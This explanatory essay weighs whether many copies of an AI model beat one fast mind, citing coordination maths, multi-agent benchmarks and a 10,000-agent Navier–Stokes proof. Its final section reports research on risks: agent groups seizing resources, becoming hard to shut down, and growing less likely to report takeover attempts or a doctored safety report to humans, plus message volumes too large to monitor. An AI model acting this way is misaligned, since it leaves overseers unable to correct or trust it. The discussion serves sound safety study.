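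| Who does the project | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One mind at human speed | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 5.1 weeks | 20 |
| One mind, 100 times as fast | 3.0 weeks | 34 |
| 1,000 copies, each 100 times as fast | 2.03 weeks | 49 |
| Unlimited copies and unlimited speed | 2 weeks | 50 |

When each step of a job depends on the one before, one fast mind is better than any number of slow ones. A company with enough chips to run a million copies of a model at 10 tokens a second might do better to run 10,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second, if its chips can run a single copy that fast. For a job that divides completely, such as answering a million unrelated questions, the two arrangements would be about equally good.

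The table also assumes that the copies can cooperate at no cost. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Suppose that one copy leads the project and spends 24 minutes, a hundredth of a 40-hour week, on each worker's results. With n workers at human speed, the project takes

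5 + 95/n + n/100 weeks

which is shortest with about 97 workers, at 7 weeks. With 1,000 workers it would take 15 weeks, because the leader would spend 10 of them reading reports.

A hierarchy removes most of this delay. If each lead reads ten workers' reports and passes a summary up to a lead at the next level, three levels are enough for 1,000 workers. Each level adds a tenth of a week, and the project takes about 5.4 weeks. But this works only if the summaries keep everything that matters.

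AI teams show similar coordination overhead at much smaller sizes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, as coordination took up more of the work.

Amodei's forecast allows for such limits. In the 2024 essay he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is only a tenfold speedup from millions of very fast geniuses. By Amdahl's law, this assumes that about a tenth of the work is experiments, trials and other steps that more copies or faster thinking can't shorten.

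### When the copies make the same mistake

Groups can be more accurate than their members if the members make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 make the same errors, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than one person alone.

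Copies of one model fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If N agents each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent ones, and a million are worth ten. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents is worth more than two.

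*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more will run into a ceiling of this kind. (Max Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone.)

Letting agents talk to each other can make their answers worse. According to *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), messages tend to move agents toward the majority view even when a minority has the right answer. But agents still need to communicate when each holds a different piece of the evidence, because none of them can solve the problem alone.

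Developers can reduce shared errors by using different models, tools and sources. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may be less diverse than two agents with different models and separate evidence. This slightly weakens the argument from copying, because copying a mind is easier than creating an independent one.

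### Do several agents beat one?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave both the same tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation. Some teams had a coordinator, some had direct communication between agents, some had both, and some only collected the work of agents that never communicated.

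The best result came from financial analysis, where teams with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for single agents. One agent could study a company's filings while a second followed the news and a third looked at its operations. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time and teams only 17 to 35 percent. Each step in these tasks depended on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team split the same job into research, checking the inventory and crafting, and used much of its budget on messages about parts that didn't need separate work.

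Across all six kinds of task, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent. Teams tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, the benefit of teams will shrink as models improve. But the teams had at most a handful of agents, and a test with a maximum score, unlike an unsolved scientific problem, leaves little room to improve on a strong single agent.

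*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well against a team that uses the same amount of computation. By the data processing inequality, a message that one agent writes from its notes can't contain more information about the answer than the notes did, and it usually contains less. An agent that keeps everything in its own context and uses it perfectly avoids this loss. Real models often use long contexts badly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when that happens or when the teams can use more computation. In their tests, which required combining several facts, a single agent matched or beat teams with the same thinking budget.

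Most other controlled comparisons have had similar results. *PACE* (2026) cites one by Nguyen and colleagues in which taking the most common answer from separate attempts matched or beat debate between agents in 93 percent of settings. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and Cai, 2026) found diminishing returns from adding identical agents.

Most of these teams consisted of models that nobody had trained to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a team to do so. Copies of a single model played a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board. Every copy got credit for the group's result, and a time limit rewarded them for working in parallel. During training, the organisations developed more layers of management, and their members reviewed each other's work more often.

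The trained organisation scored 39 percent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 24 percent for the same model working alone. Over 16 tests, its average advantage was 3.6 percentage points. When Zarov and colleagues gave the single agent as many tokens as the whole organisation had used, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain but took roughly three times as long. So most of the improvement came from using more tokens, and the organisation's main advantage was speed. Two other models did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, which suggests that AI teams need training.

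### Ten thousand agents and two rejected papers

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. By then, work on the problem had used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages.

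At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would need 41 years to write that much. The agents seem to have worked separately most of the time, since they wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed the result. That month, Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that no person had yet verified all 166 pages and that the run had cost millions of dollars.

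This is the best evidence so far that a very large group of AI systems can do what no human group has done. It is weaker evidence that human-level minds are enough, because OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers also chose which problem to focus on, gave groups of agents different versions of it, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent with the same budget, so nobody can say how much using 10,000 agents helped.

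Large groups are well suited to finding proofs because a correct proof is easy to recognise. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success and a computer can check the results, a group making 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly find at least one correct proof. If each attempt has only one chance in a trillion, the group's chance of success is about one in 100 million. On problems where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, the group may produce a good answer without noticing it.

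Translating a program into another language is also a promising job for many copies, because much of the work divides into separate files and the old program's behaviour shows what the new one should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He works for Anthropic, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs in a published Anthropic product that the new version was already running there.

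Agents have done much worse at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

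More copies of the agents might not have saved those papers. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems had given them plenty of reviews, pointing out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, but they needed to redesign the research. The study covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since improved on. Still, if every agent stops too early, running a thousand of them is unlikely to produce much better work than running one.

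### The case for a single mind

A mind much smarter than a person might solve problems that no number of human-level minds could. Nobody expects a million chimpanzees to design a telescope, however long they work on it. If there is a similar gap above human ability, even a country of human-level minds could not cross it. The comparison may not hold, because people, unlike chimpanzees, can write down what they learn and build on it for centuries. It is hard to know in advance which problems human-level minds still couldn't solve.

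The results at equal budgets fit reasonably well with the argument in *Superintelligence 5* that one fast mind could do anything a comparable group could. The argument is weaker when chips can't run one mind fast enough, or when the problem involves more material than one mind can consider at once.

Evans and colleagues think that even a single mind works best when it acts like a group. In earlier research, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate conversations between different points of view while they think, and that prompting for more of this improved accuracy. They take this as evidence that intelligence is social. But the finding also supports the opposing view that one mind can be enough, because a model that can simulate several points of view has less need for a second model.

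A reader of *SRG 4* doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they already are. Another replied that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit on its intelligence, and a third pointed out that most of that intelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right, and it applies to groups of AI systems too. Better organisation can multiply what the members do, but the largest gains may come when the group designs better members, as Bostrom expects.

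It is also unclear whether 10,000 copies with the same weights and shared notes are many minds or one. For safety, this matters less than whether they pursue the same aims and can coordinate.

### Failures between agents

If groups can be superintelligent when their members aren't, testing each model separately could miss the danger. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have different skills but aren't generally intelligent on their own. They propose confining agents' dealings with each other to controlled markets, with auditable records and reputations that agents can lose.

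A group of AI minds could form without anyone designing it. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) describes how separate AI services from different companies might organise themselves into larger systems that their makers don't understand. Methods for aligning one model might not work on such a system.

Zarov and colleagues warn that if a group performs better as it gets larger, a more capable group may have an incentive to seize resources to grow. They also warn that training on long projects may produce groups that are hard to shut down.

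Training agents to cooperate may also weaken human oversight. In Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, both before and after training. But as training went on, they became less likely to tell a human about an attempted takeover or a cyberattack. In a third test, about a doctored safety report, the rate at which they told a human fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect the declines occurred because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the group, but they haven't tested that explanation.

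A group has to communicate, which gives overseers something to monitor, but there can be too many messages for people to read. Reading the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages at one minute each would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Other AI systems could read them much faster, but if they were copies of the same model, they might miss the same things.

Evans and colleagues would rely on institutions, much as societies rely on courts and auditors instead of assuming that everyone is honest. They suggest that governments run AI systems with their own explicit values to check companies' systems, and that companies' systems check the governments' in turn. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that a country of geniuses in a data centre might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Unlike the citizens of a real country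 of that size, a million copies of one model might not disagree with one another or be able to refuse orders.
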